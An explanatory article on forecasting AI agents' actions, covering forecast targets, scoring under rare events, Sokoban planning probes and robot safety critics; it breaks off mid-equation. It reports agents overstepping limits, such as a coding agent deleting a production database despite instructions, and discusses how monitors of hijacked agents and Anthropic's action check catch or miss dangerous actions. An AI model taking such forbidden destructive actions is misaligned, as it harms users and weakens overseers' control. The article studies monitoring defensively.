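# Predicting an AI Agent's Actions Before It Takes Them

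## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in a series of actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next. The actions may be moves in a puzzle, motor commands to a robot arm or, for the agents that companies now build on large language models, shell commands, emails and payments. Some of these are hard to undo. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A forecast that arrives before such a command runs leaves time to stop it. Researchers have forecast the actions of many kinds of agent, but their results are hard to compare without knowing exactly what each forecaster predicted and which score the researchers reported.

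### Agents, policies and world models

A user has asked a coding agent to free up space on a server, and the agent has listed the folders and is about to delete files. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary for describing this situation. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and reward. The environment is everything the agent acts on, which here means the server, its files and the user, who may reply. At step t the environment is in a state, S(t). The agent chooses an action, A(t), using its policy, π, a learned rule that gives every action a probability in every state. For the file agent, the policy is the language model together with its instructions and the software that passes its commands to the server. After the action, the environment moves to a new state,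 S(t+1), with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action.

A world model is a learned approximation of that last step. Given a state and an action, it predicts what the environment will do. Together, a policy and a world model produce a rollout. The policy picks a command, the world model predicts what the server would return, the policy picks its next command based on that prediction, and so on, without changing any real files.

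It may seem that anyone who holds the policy already knows what the agent will do. They know what it would do in a given state, but not which states are coming. Even for the action one step ahead, the calculation is

P(A(t+1) = a | S(t), A(t)) = Σₛ P(S(t+1) = s | S(t), A(t)) × π(a | s)

where the sum runs over every state s that could come next. Only the last factor is the policy. The one before it belongs to the environment. If the agent's next command depends on whether a folder turns out to hold two gigabytes or two hundred, the policy alone cannot settle the matter. A perfect world model would allow an exact answer, as Chung and colleagues note, though they consider that impractical in most settings. And a poor world model does more than blur the forecast. It can present the agent with states that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the agent was trained, and the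 agent's behavior there may not match its behavior on the real server.

The policy may also act at random. Language models usually sample each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of real software problems. Repeated runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small early differences led to different solutions. Success rates still varied from run to run at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely word. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) attributes such remaining variation to tool outputs, feedback from the environment, rounding in floating-point arithmetic and hardware differences.

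Some parts of an agent's behavior vary more than others. Yagubyan (2026, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*) ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 across repeated runs, while the arguments passed to those tools scored only 0.69. The differences in arguments did little harm in those tasks, but they can do more when an agent is deleting files. A forecaster might predict with some confidence that a delete command is coming and still not know which folder the agent will delete.

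### Four targets

There are at least four different things one might want to know about the file agent. The most literal is its next actions:

P(A(t+1), …, A(t+L) | S(t), A(t))

Here L is the horizon, the number of steps ahead being forecast. This target is demanding because every step must be correct. A forecast that gets the deletion right but the harmless listing command before it wrong still fails. When Chung and colleagues tested agents on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they gave no credit unless all five forecast moves were correct.

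Often the exact commands don't matter and the question is whether some event will happen, such as the deletion of anything outside the temporary folder. Let g(s, a) equal 1 when action a in state s counts as that event, and 0 otherwise. The target is then

P(g(S(t+k), A(t+k)) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to L | S(t), A(t))

A longer horizon can only raise this probability, so "the agent will probably delete something important" means little without a fixed L. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 short action sequences, tests what it calls predictive monitoring. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must judge whether the sequence is heading toward such a step. Detecting unethical behavior from the whole sequence is easier, but by then it is too late to prevent it.

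In a third case, the agent has proposed a command and the software is holding it for a check. The action is known, so the forecast is of its consequences, P(S(t+1), …, S(t+L) | S(t), A(t) = a), where a is the proposed deletion. These depend on facts such as whether a backup exists and whether another program needs the folder. A check that forecasts such consequences and can warn or block is a predictive guardrail, and it depends more on knowledge of the environment than on knowledge of the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident that shows why the command itself may not be enough. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning lines of development in a code repository, and the agent listed the branches on the shared remote server and issued a command to delete a batch of them. The command was clear, but it targeted shared branches, and the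 user may have meant only the local copies.

The last target is a rate, such as the share of all uses in which the agent will wrongly delete files. A company needs this number to decide whether to release an agent. Because the rate averages over all the situations users will bring, it helps very little in predicting what the agent will do with a particular folder. Good forecasts for single cases also don't give a good estimate of the rate unless the mix of cases resembles real use.

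Forecasts can come from several sources. One is an outside model, such as the check Anthropic uses for its coding agent, Claude Code. A separate language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own prose, so the agent's justifications cannot sway the verdict. Another source is a simulator, which runs the policy inside a world model. Someone with access to the agent's internals can read its activations, the numbers its neural network computes on the way to an output. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose. One can also ask the agent to predict its own actions. Self-prediction is most interesting if the agent has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

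### Scoring a forecaster when danger is rare

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurs, is 0.01%. Suppose also that a forecaster flags 90% of the dangerous actions (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
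| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 0.9% (9 out of roughly 1,009). Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 99.0%. A program that always outputs "safe" has a higher accuracy, 99.99%, but a recall of zero. For even half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the forecaster could raise only about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless actions.

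Most forecasters produce a score, and someone sets the threshold above which a score raises a flag. Lowering the threshold flags more dangerous actions but also more harmless ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random dangerous case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing methods but a poor guide to what share of flags will be false alarms in practice. If the forecaster in the table outputs only "flag" or "no flag", its AUROC is 0.945, counting ties as half.

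Precision does depend on the base rate. Writing b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this formula to detectors of agents taken over by planted instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and with attacks in 0.1% it fell to 0.0040. The choice of harmless test cases mattered about as much. At the 2% attack rate, precision was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all were difficult. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and at those rates almost any decent detector looks precise. Precision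 can be low even when bad cases are not extremely rare. *PreAct-Bench* gives an example in which 8% of cases are bad and a detector catches 90% of the bad cases and passes 90% of the good ones, yet only 44% of its flags are correct.

Anthropic reports that its own check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by company employees and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, as in the table, those rates would give a precision of about 2%. The miss rate is less certain than the false-block rate because the sample is so small, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Recall is hard to measure because agents rarely attempt dangerous actions in real sessions, and someone has to capture and label each attempt.

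Whether a precision of 2% is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. In Anthropic's system, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Chung and colleagues worry about the case where it shuts the agent down. The false-alarm rate per action is misleading in that case, because a long task gives the forecaster many chances to be wrong. At 1% per action, and if the errors are independent, 63% of harmless tasks with 100 actions will trigger at least one alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence sets off an alarm at any step. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers this risk a little. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe for imminent leaks of information had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call. If its errors had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one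 flag, but the observed figure was 59%.

Forecasters that output probabilities can also be scored on calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the actions it gives an 80% chance of causing damage will do so. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into bins, finding the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Calibration alone is a weak test. A forecaster that gave every action in the table a 0.01% chance of danger would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, rewards both calibration and separation, but when events are rare, even a constant forecast of zero scores well. Its Brier score would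 be 0.0001 for the actions in the table.

### When the tests find nothing

Tests for rare behavior most often record no events. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So after n trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, and said it applies to more than 30 trials.

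Suppose the file agent completes 300 test sessions without a wrongful deletion. Its true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 1,000 wrongful deletions in 100,000 sessions. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the testers would need 30,000 clean sessions. Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and finds that 299 clean trials are needed to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. When harms are rarer, clean results do little to distinguish one rate from another. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts are 0.77 times as likely from a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts as from one that does so once in 2,000, which barely shifts the odds between them. Estimating much lower rates requires other methods, which make their own assumptions.

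Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test in which none of 720 attempts to hijack its agents through planted instructions succeeded. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate, but it assumes that the trials are independent, which is easy to overlook. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the effective number of trials is closer to 72 and the bound is closer to 4%. Either bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

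### Forecasts that change what happens

If the forecaster flags the deletion and the software blocks it, the outcome cannot show whether the flag was correct, because the files survive either way. Actions that pass the check still run, so some of the misses come to light. Flagged actions never run, so the log of a working guardrail lacks the outcomes needed to measure its precision. A perfect guardrail and one that raised only false alarms would both leave logs in which no flagged action did damage. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where doctors forecast an illness in order to prevent it, and acting on the forecast changes the data later used to judge the model.

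There are ways around this, but each has a drawback. Evaluators can record the forecasts and let the actions proceed, which is sensible in a sandbox but reckless on a production server. They can have people review the blocked commands afterward, but then the score measures agreement with the reviewers. They can also plant cases whose answer is known. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison is clean, but clearly dangerous commands are probably easier to catch than the ambiguous ones that agents produce by themselves. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, its check had identified the danger but misjudged whether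 the user had consented.

A block also changes what happens after it, so an earlier forecast of the next five commands describes a sequence that can no longer occur. Claude Code receives the refusal and looks for another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns control to the user.

Showing the forecast to the agent can change its action even if nothing blocks it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this feedback made valid economic forecasts impossible, since a published forecast changes the economy it describes. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the later reply that a forecast can equal the outcome it causes if outcomes respond continuously to forecasts. Suppose the file agent, when shown a forecast q that it will delete the folder, deletes it with probability 0.6 − 0.5q. With no forecast shown, that probability is 60%. If the forecaster displays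 60%, the probability falls to 30%, so the forecast is 30 percentage points too high. A displayed forecast of 40% is correct because the agent then deletes the folder with probability 40%.

Continuity can fail, as with an agent that deletes the folder whenever the displayed forecast is under 50% and spares it otherwise. No single forecast is correct for this agent. If a forecaster alternated between 49% and 51%, the agent would delete the folder half the time, and the forecaster would count as calibrated when both numbers are put in the same bin. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that calibrated forecasts are achievable in general even when forecasts affect outcomes, but adds that they are not always desirable. In this example, the forecaster would cause every deletion it was supposed to warn about, because the agent would have spared the folder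 if the display had read 51%.

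## Sokoban agents: predicting the next five moves

Chung and colleagues compared methods for forecasting the actions of four kinds of agent playing Sokoban, a puzzle game. To their knowledge, nobody had formally made this comparison before. In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. Levels vary a great deal and often have more than one solution, so being able to solve a level isn't enough to predict which solution a particular agent will use.

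### The four agents

Two of the agents plan explicitly, meaning they try out moves in a world model before making them. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, does this with a hand-written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. In this experiment, it runs 100 simulations before every move, branching out from the current board. It returns most often to branches where its networks predict high rewards, then plays the move it has tried most. Thinker also has a world model but no fixed search procedure. Instead, it learns through training how to use extra actions that operate the model.

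DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, has no world model. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced it as a general network to test whether planning would emerge from ordinary reinforcement learning. Its memory is a stack of grids that line up with the squares of the board, and it updates this memory over several internal "ticks" before each move. DRC behaves as if it plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report that making it stand still and compute for six steps at the start of a level raises its success rate by 4.7%. The last agent, IMPALA, has no planner and shows no sign of planning, and agents of its type usually do badly at puzzles like Sokoban.

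### Reading the agent or simulating it

After training each agent for 25 million moves, Chung and colleagues recorded its play and used the recordings to train a second neural network, the predictor. In the baseline version, the predictor receives only the current board and the move the agent has just chosen, and predicts the five moves after that. The two forecasting methods give the predictor different additional inputs.

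With the inner-state method, the predictor also receives part of the agent's computation. For MuZero, this is the most visited rollout, a sequence of imagined boards, moves and rewards. MuZero may not follow that rollout, because it searches again after every real move and the new search may favor a different one. For Thinker, the predictor gets all the rollouts, since nobody can tell in advance which one the agent will follow. For DRC, it gets the agent's memory at every tick, and for IMPALA, it gets the output of the last layer in the part of the network that processes the board.

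The simulation method treats the agent as a black box. The researchers train a world model alongside the agent, let the agent play five moves inside it, and give the rollout to the predictor. In their slides, they compare the inner-state method to recording an animal's neurons, and the simulation method to putting the animal in an artificial world and watching what it does. They simulated only DRC and IMPALA, because MuZero and Thinker would have had to plan inside each simulated move, which requires a world model that can run for ten steps instead of five. The world model must also produce the same kind of input the agent normally receives. In Sokoban that is a picture of a small board, but for a self-driving car it would be camera footage, and the researchers doubt that the method suits such cases.

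The predictors were trained on 1,000 to 50,000 transitions (single steps of play) and tested on 10,000 more from levels they had not seen. The agents played greedily, always making the move with the highest probability, and Sokoban has no randomness, so a perfect predictor could in principle have scored 100%. If an agent instead sampled its actions, and its most likely action had a 95% chance at each step, even a predictor with complete knowledge would get all five right only 77% of the time.

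### What the predictors got right

With 50,000 training transitions, the baseline predicted all five of MuZero's next moves in 40% of cases, rising to 87% with MuZero's plan. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The inner-state method improved predictions less for DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues call both improvements moderate in the paper, but downgrade IMPALA's to minimal in the slides.

Predictors for DRC and IMPALA that were given a rollout from the world model did better than predictors given MuZero's and Thinker's plans. This is because the world model was so close to the real game that watching the agent in it was almost the same as watching it play the real game. MuZero's plan is also a rollout in a world model, so both successful forecasts came from good simulations. The main difference is that MuZero ran its simulation itself, for its own purposes.

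The researchers also tested event prediction. They painted a random empty tile blue, which had no effect on the game, and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They scored the predictions by F1, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when precision P and recall R are both high. Using MuZero's and Thinker's plans raised the score. Using the inner states of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because representing the tile did not help those agents earn reward. The world models did represent it, since the researchers had added a training penalty for errors anywhere on the predicted board. The training did not specify which event would later be tested.

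Walking onto a blue tile is harmless, but the result is relevant to dangerous side effects because many of them may also have had no influence on the agent's reward. An agent's activations could be a poor basis for predicting consequences it had no reason to track during training. The test provides much less evidence about rare events. If walking onto a blue tile had been as rare as the dangerous actions in the earlier example, one in 10,000, it would have occurred about five times in the largest training set and once in the test set.

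### Degrading the world model

Good world models are hard to obtain outside small games, so Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment with deliberately bad ones. In one version, they shrank the world model by cutting its internal channels from 128 to 32. In another, they cancelled a random 25% of the agent's moves, which a deterministic world model cannot represent. In a third, they displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position. When the researchers fed in five upward moves, the small model showed the agent pushing a box through a wall and lost the blue tile. The agent gradually faded from the predicted board in the version with cancelled moves, and vanished in the version with shifted positions.

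Action forecasts based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulating DRC and IMPALA. The researchers show the losses only as curves, on axes that extend to a drop of 60 percentage points. They argue that a plan can still predict the agent's actions when it gets the board wrong, because the agent tends to follow it anyway. MuZero's search needs good predictions of reward and value, not of the exact board. A simulated agent, however, has to react to the faulty boards, which may be out of distribution.

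This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The plans came from one pair of agents and the simulations from another, so the agents could account for part of the difference. The researchers also trained only one agent per algorithm for each degraded setting, compared with three in the main experiment. With the misplaced display, all four agents played badly. For the blue tile, neither method was consistently better, and knowing the agent's moves is little help when the forecaster's model no longer tracks the tile correctly.

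### How errors compound

If each forecast move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole five-move sequence is correct with probability p⁵. On that assumption, MuZero's 87% corresponds to about 97% per move and the baseline's 40% to about 83%, so a forecaster that gets five out of six moves right will still get most five-move sequences wrong. The median solution length in the standard training levels is 30 moves, according to Taufeeque and colleagues. At the same per-move rates, a 30-move forecast would be entirely correct 43% of the time with the plan and 0.4% of the time without it.

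Treating errors on the five moves as independent is a simplification, because an early error often makes the later moves wrong too. In the extreme case, where every failed forecast is wrong on all five moves, MuZero's per-move accuracy would also be 87%.

Rollouts also accumulate errors, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If the model misplaces a box at step two, the simulated agent reacts to the wrong position at step three. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) surveys the remedies and concludes that several help but none eliminates the problem. How fast the errors grow depends on the model and the environment. In *BeJEPA* (2026), a model predicted a humanoid robot's movements over as many as 64 steps of 20 milliseconds, and the error in its internal features grew roughly in proportion to time. Its predictions of the robot's position and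 heading stayed close for about eight steps and then drifted. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found that errors grew exponentially in one world model, MoSim, which had been fairly accurate over short horizons, and much more slowly in three others. On one task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero's world model to predict five steps ahead in five games, then ran it for longer. The accuracy of the longer predictions depended on the game. In Go and Gomoku, the predicted boards accumulated errors but still followed the real game. In three Atari games, the predictions became much worse beyond five steps. MuZero still played well because its search compensated for many of the errors, although very large searches made its play worse. The Sokoban forecasts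 did not test world models beyond the number of steps they were trained to predict, since Chung and colleagues had trained theirs for the same five steps that they asked the predictors to forecast.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model predicted values less accurately for sequences of moves that the agent was unlikely to make, as one would expect of a model that learns from the agent's own play. A simulator trained on an agent's ordinary behavior may therefore be least accurate for the unusual actions a safety team most wants to foresee.

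One way to limit compounding errors is to predict several steps in a single pass instead of feeding each predicted state back in. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for text-based environments, using a model that takes the whole list of coming actions and writes out the change each one causes. At a horizon of ten steps, the model scored 12.3% higher in relative terms than the best comparison model on one benchmark and 9.3% higher on another, and cut the error by nearly 30% on a third. When the researchers planted a false fact in the starting state, its effect faded over the following steps, whereas a step-by-step rollout carried it forward. But the model needs the list of actions in advance. It could check the consequences of a plan like MuZero's, but an agent such as DRC has to see each new state before it chooses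 its next move.

### Plans inside an agent without a planner

Chung and colleagues could not tell why DRC's memory had improved their forecasts. The memory might have contained a plan, or just described the board in a form that was easier to learn from. Chung and Krueger later worked with a team that looked inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the team trained a DRC agent for 250 million transitions and fitted probes to its memory. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

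The simplest probes used only the 32 memory values for a single square and had just 160 parameters each, but they did far better than probes given the raw board. When the researchers drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate over those steps.

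A probe can pick up information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's memory and found that the plan stored there steers its moves. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probes' vectors to the memory to mark the short route as one the agent would never use and to direct the agent toward the long one. Edits to the third layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. When the edits targeted a box's route instead, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

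Those levels were simple and handmade. On hard levels from a standard collection, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. This task is in some ways easier than forecasting MuZero's next five moves, where the results look much weaker. The probe predicts the direction in which a box will leave a square but not when, and it doesn't predict how the agent will walk between pushes. A probe for the agent's own path had an F1 of 72.3%, compared with 86.4% for boxes. The researchers also excluded the first five steps of each level, when the plan was still forming.

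Early forecasts may be the most useful, but the same experiments show why they are difficult. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain computing time. A forecaster reading the agent's memory at the start of such a circle would see an unfinished plan. The box probe's F1 at that point was 51%, compared with 68% at matched moments when the agent was not circling.

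Much the same team later identified DRC's plans without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the agent's memory and found 59 that held its planned routes. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some channels were informative up to about ten steps ahead, and others until the end of the level. Clearing what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

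Editing these channels directly also controlled the agent's own movements better than editing through probes, with a success rate of 53.2% compared with 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes put some weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Such a probe can predict well under familiar conditions, but it may fail without warning when the correlation no longer holds.

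The channels also helped settle how DRC builds its plans. Bush's team had described something like a simultaneous search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, but their evidence was mostly visual, and their 2024 experiments had shown little sign that the network weighed competing plans. The later analysis traced the process in the network's weights. The network extends short stretches of route from both ends. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase it, and where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

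AI systems can now do part of this analysis. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a trained Sokoban agent to a group of AI research agents without web access and asked them whether it planned. On average, the group recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings. It did best at finding probes and worse at interventions, and it missed the two-way search. The original paper may have been in the underlying language models' training data, but memory alone probably does not explain the result, because two other research systems, built on some of the same models, recovered at most 19.2%.

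These results come from a network with about 1.3 million parameters, whose memory lines up with the board square by square, so the researchers knew where to look. Even within Sokoban, the plans have a limited reach. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to larger boards, and it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, however much computing time it had. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

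## Robot controllers with a learned estimate of danger

Chung and colleagues tried to predict a Sokoban agent's exact moves, but researchers who work on robot safety mostly predict only whether the robot will fail. A robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets can follow thousands of slightly different paths, and most of the differences don't matter as long as the sweets stay in the bag. Researchers also need the prediction within a fraction of a second, while there is still time to replace the action. One common tool is a safety critic, a neural network that takes the current state and a proposed action and estimates how likely the action is to lead to failure later.

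### How a safety critic scores an action

Nobody can label a robot's actions with their true chances of eventual failure. The robot's log shows only what state it was in, what it did, what state came next and whether that state was a failure, such as a fall or a collision. A safety critic learns from these records through a recursion:

Q_risk(s, a) = E[c + (1 − c) · γ · Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the proposed action, s′ is the state that follows and a′ is the action the robot takes there. The value c is 1 if s′ is a failure and 0 if it isn't. After a failure the episode ends, so the second term is zero and the score is 1. Otherwise, the score is the critic's score for the next state and action, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. E is the average over everything that could happen next. Each training update computes the right-hand side for a recorded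 step and adjusts the network so that its output for the left-hand side moves closer to that value. High scores gradually spread backward from the failures to the actions that led to them.

Suppose γ is 0.9. An action that is certain to cause failure scores 1 if the failure comes at the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, 0.81 if it comes two steps later, and so on. Software that blocks every action scoring above 0.3 will block actions up to 12 steps before a certain failure, because 0.9¹¹ is 0.31 and 0.9¹² is 0.28. The discount therefore acts as a soft horizon. The score equals the chance that the robot fails before a timer runs out, if the timer has a 10% chance of running out after each step and so lasts ten steps on average.

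One drawback is that the score mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. A score of 0.31 could mean that failure is certain in 12 steps or that it has a 31% chance of happening at the next step. Setting γ to 1 would give the probability of ever failing, but Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that when γ was too high, high scores spread so widely that safe states became hard to tell from unsafe ones. For their physical robot, they chose a γ of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05. They set c by the current state instead of the next one, so a certain failure at the next step scores γ. With these settings, the robot can take an action that is certain to lead to failure if the failure is more than five steps away.

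### What the robot is assumed to do next

The recursion needs a next action, a′, which some policy has to supply. The danger of driving toward a wall depends on whether the driver will brake, so a critic's score is a forecast about one particular later policy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to be Safe* that if the critic learns from everything the robot did in training, including its early random movements, a cautious action can look dangerous because the robot did something reckless right after it.

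The researchers' solution was to collect the critic's training data with a policy that the critic already restricts, so that safe actions usually follow safe actions. This made the training data depend on the critic itself, which rejected most safe actions at the start of training. In practice, they therefore computed the critic's training targets using next actions from the unrestricted policy.

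Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In each, the agent first practiced an easier task in which failures were acceptable, then learned a harder one while the critic screened its actions. In the first simulation, an agent with unsteady steps had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by going the long way around. It fell about 1% of the time while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practiced walking at 0.3 meters per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4. With a standard learning algorithm and no critic, it fell about three times as often. In the third, a robotic hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any of the comparison methods, but rotated it better with the standard algorithm. The paper shows total failures only as curves.

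A low fall rate doesn't prove that the critic forecasts well, since a robot that does very little will rarely fall. The researchers say that their restricted policy could be overly cautious on the cube task. When no sampled action scored below the threshold, the software took the lowest-scoring one, which typically steadied the robot but limited what it could achieve in the rest of the episode. The threshold did control how much risk the agent took. At 0.05 the agent walked around the lava pits, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

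### Where the examples of failure come from

A critic can't learn to predict failures from training data that contains none, because if c is 0 in every record, scoring every action zero satisfies the recursion. The robot could discover failures by itself, but on real hardware each one may break something and someone has to reset the scene. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore staged failures in advance. For navigation tasks, they started the robot in various places and drove it at the nearest obstacle. For a simulated task in which a gripper had to pull out one block without toppling the others, they added random noise to the controls near the blocks.

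In their system, the task policy proposes each action. If the critic's score is above the threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained to bring the score down, acts instead. The task policy then learns as if its own proposal had produced the result. Without this relabeling, the task policy rarely completed the task, because it could not learn which of its proposals triggered a recovery.

They compared this system with five earlier safety methods on six simulated tasks, using the ratio of successes to failures. Its ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images, its ratio was about three times that of the next best method, though they tested only two other algorithms and ran each three times. Like Srinivasan and colleagues, they report failure counts only as curves.

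Performance was much worse without the staged examples, while switching off the critic's later updates did less harm. The block task used 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 contained failures. The system still did well with 1,000 steps, which would include only about 18 failures if the mix were the same.

For each failure that still happened, Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the critic had already triggered the recovery policy. In the block task it had done so in more than 95% of cases, so the forecast was right, but either it came too late or the recovery was too weak. On the surgical robot the figure was 0%, even though 649 of its 6,000 training steps contained staged failures. The researchers conclude that the critic was the weak point there. Collisions staged by driving at an obstacle may differ from those a robot has while attempting a task. These percentages are lower than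 the critic's true recall, because they leave out accidents that the recovery policy prevented.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, handled scarce data differently, by making the critic overestimate danger on purpose so that its errors would slow the robot down instead of causing accidents. They added a term to its training that raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the recorded data. The effects cancel when the policy's actions match the recorded ones, but the score rises when the policy proposes an action missing from the data. An action with a true risk of 20% might score 35%, so a threshold of 30% would block it.

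In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, this method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. The paper again shows total failures as curves. The method did not need failures collected beforehand, but the robot had to fail sometimes during training. It failed quite a few times even when the researchers set the permitted failure rate to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early on. In a car simulation, collecting 1,000 labeled examples in advance reduced failures further.

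If the critic overestimates danger so much that every action's score is too high, no action passes and the robot stops. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore let the software check up to 100 actions and, if none passes, take the one with the lowest score. They also proved an upper bound on the probability of failure during training, but they acknowledge that this workaround breaks the guarantee early on, when it is most needed.

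### When failure can no longer be avoided

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a controller that tries to find the point after which a failure, such as sweets spilling from a bag, can no longer be prevented. That point may come some time before any sweets fall. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, can find it, but the method normally requires equations for how everything moves, and nobody has good equations for a soft bag of sweets. The researchers replaced the equations with a world model that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. They call the result a latent safety filter.

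The filter's central calculation is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

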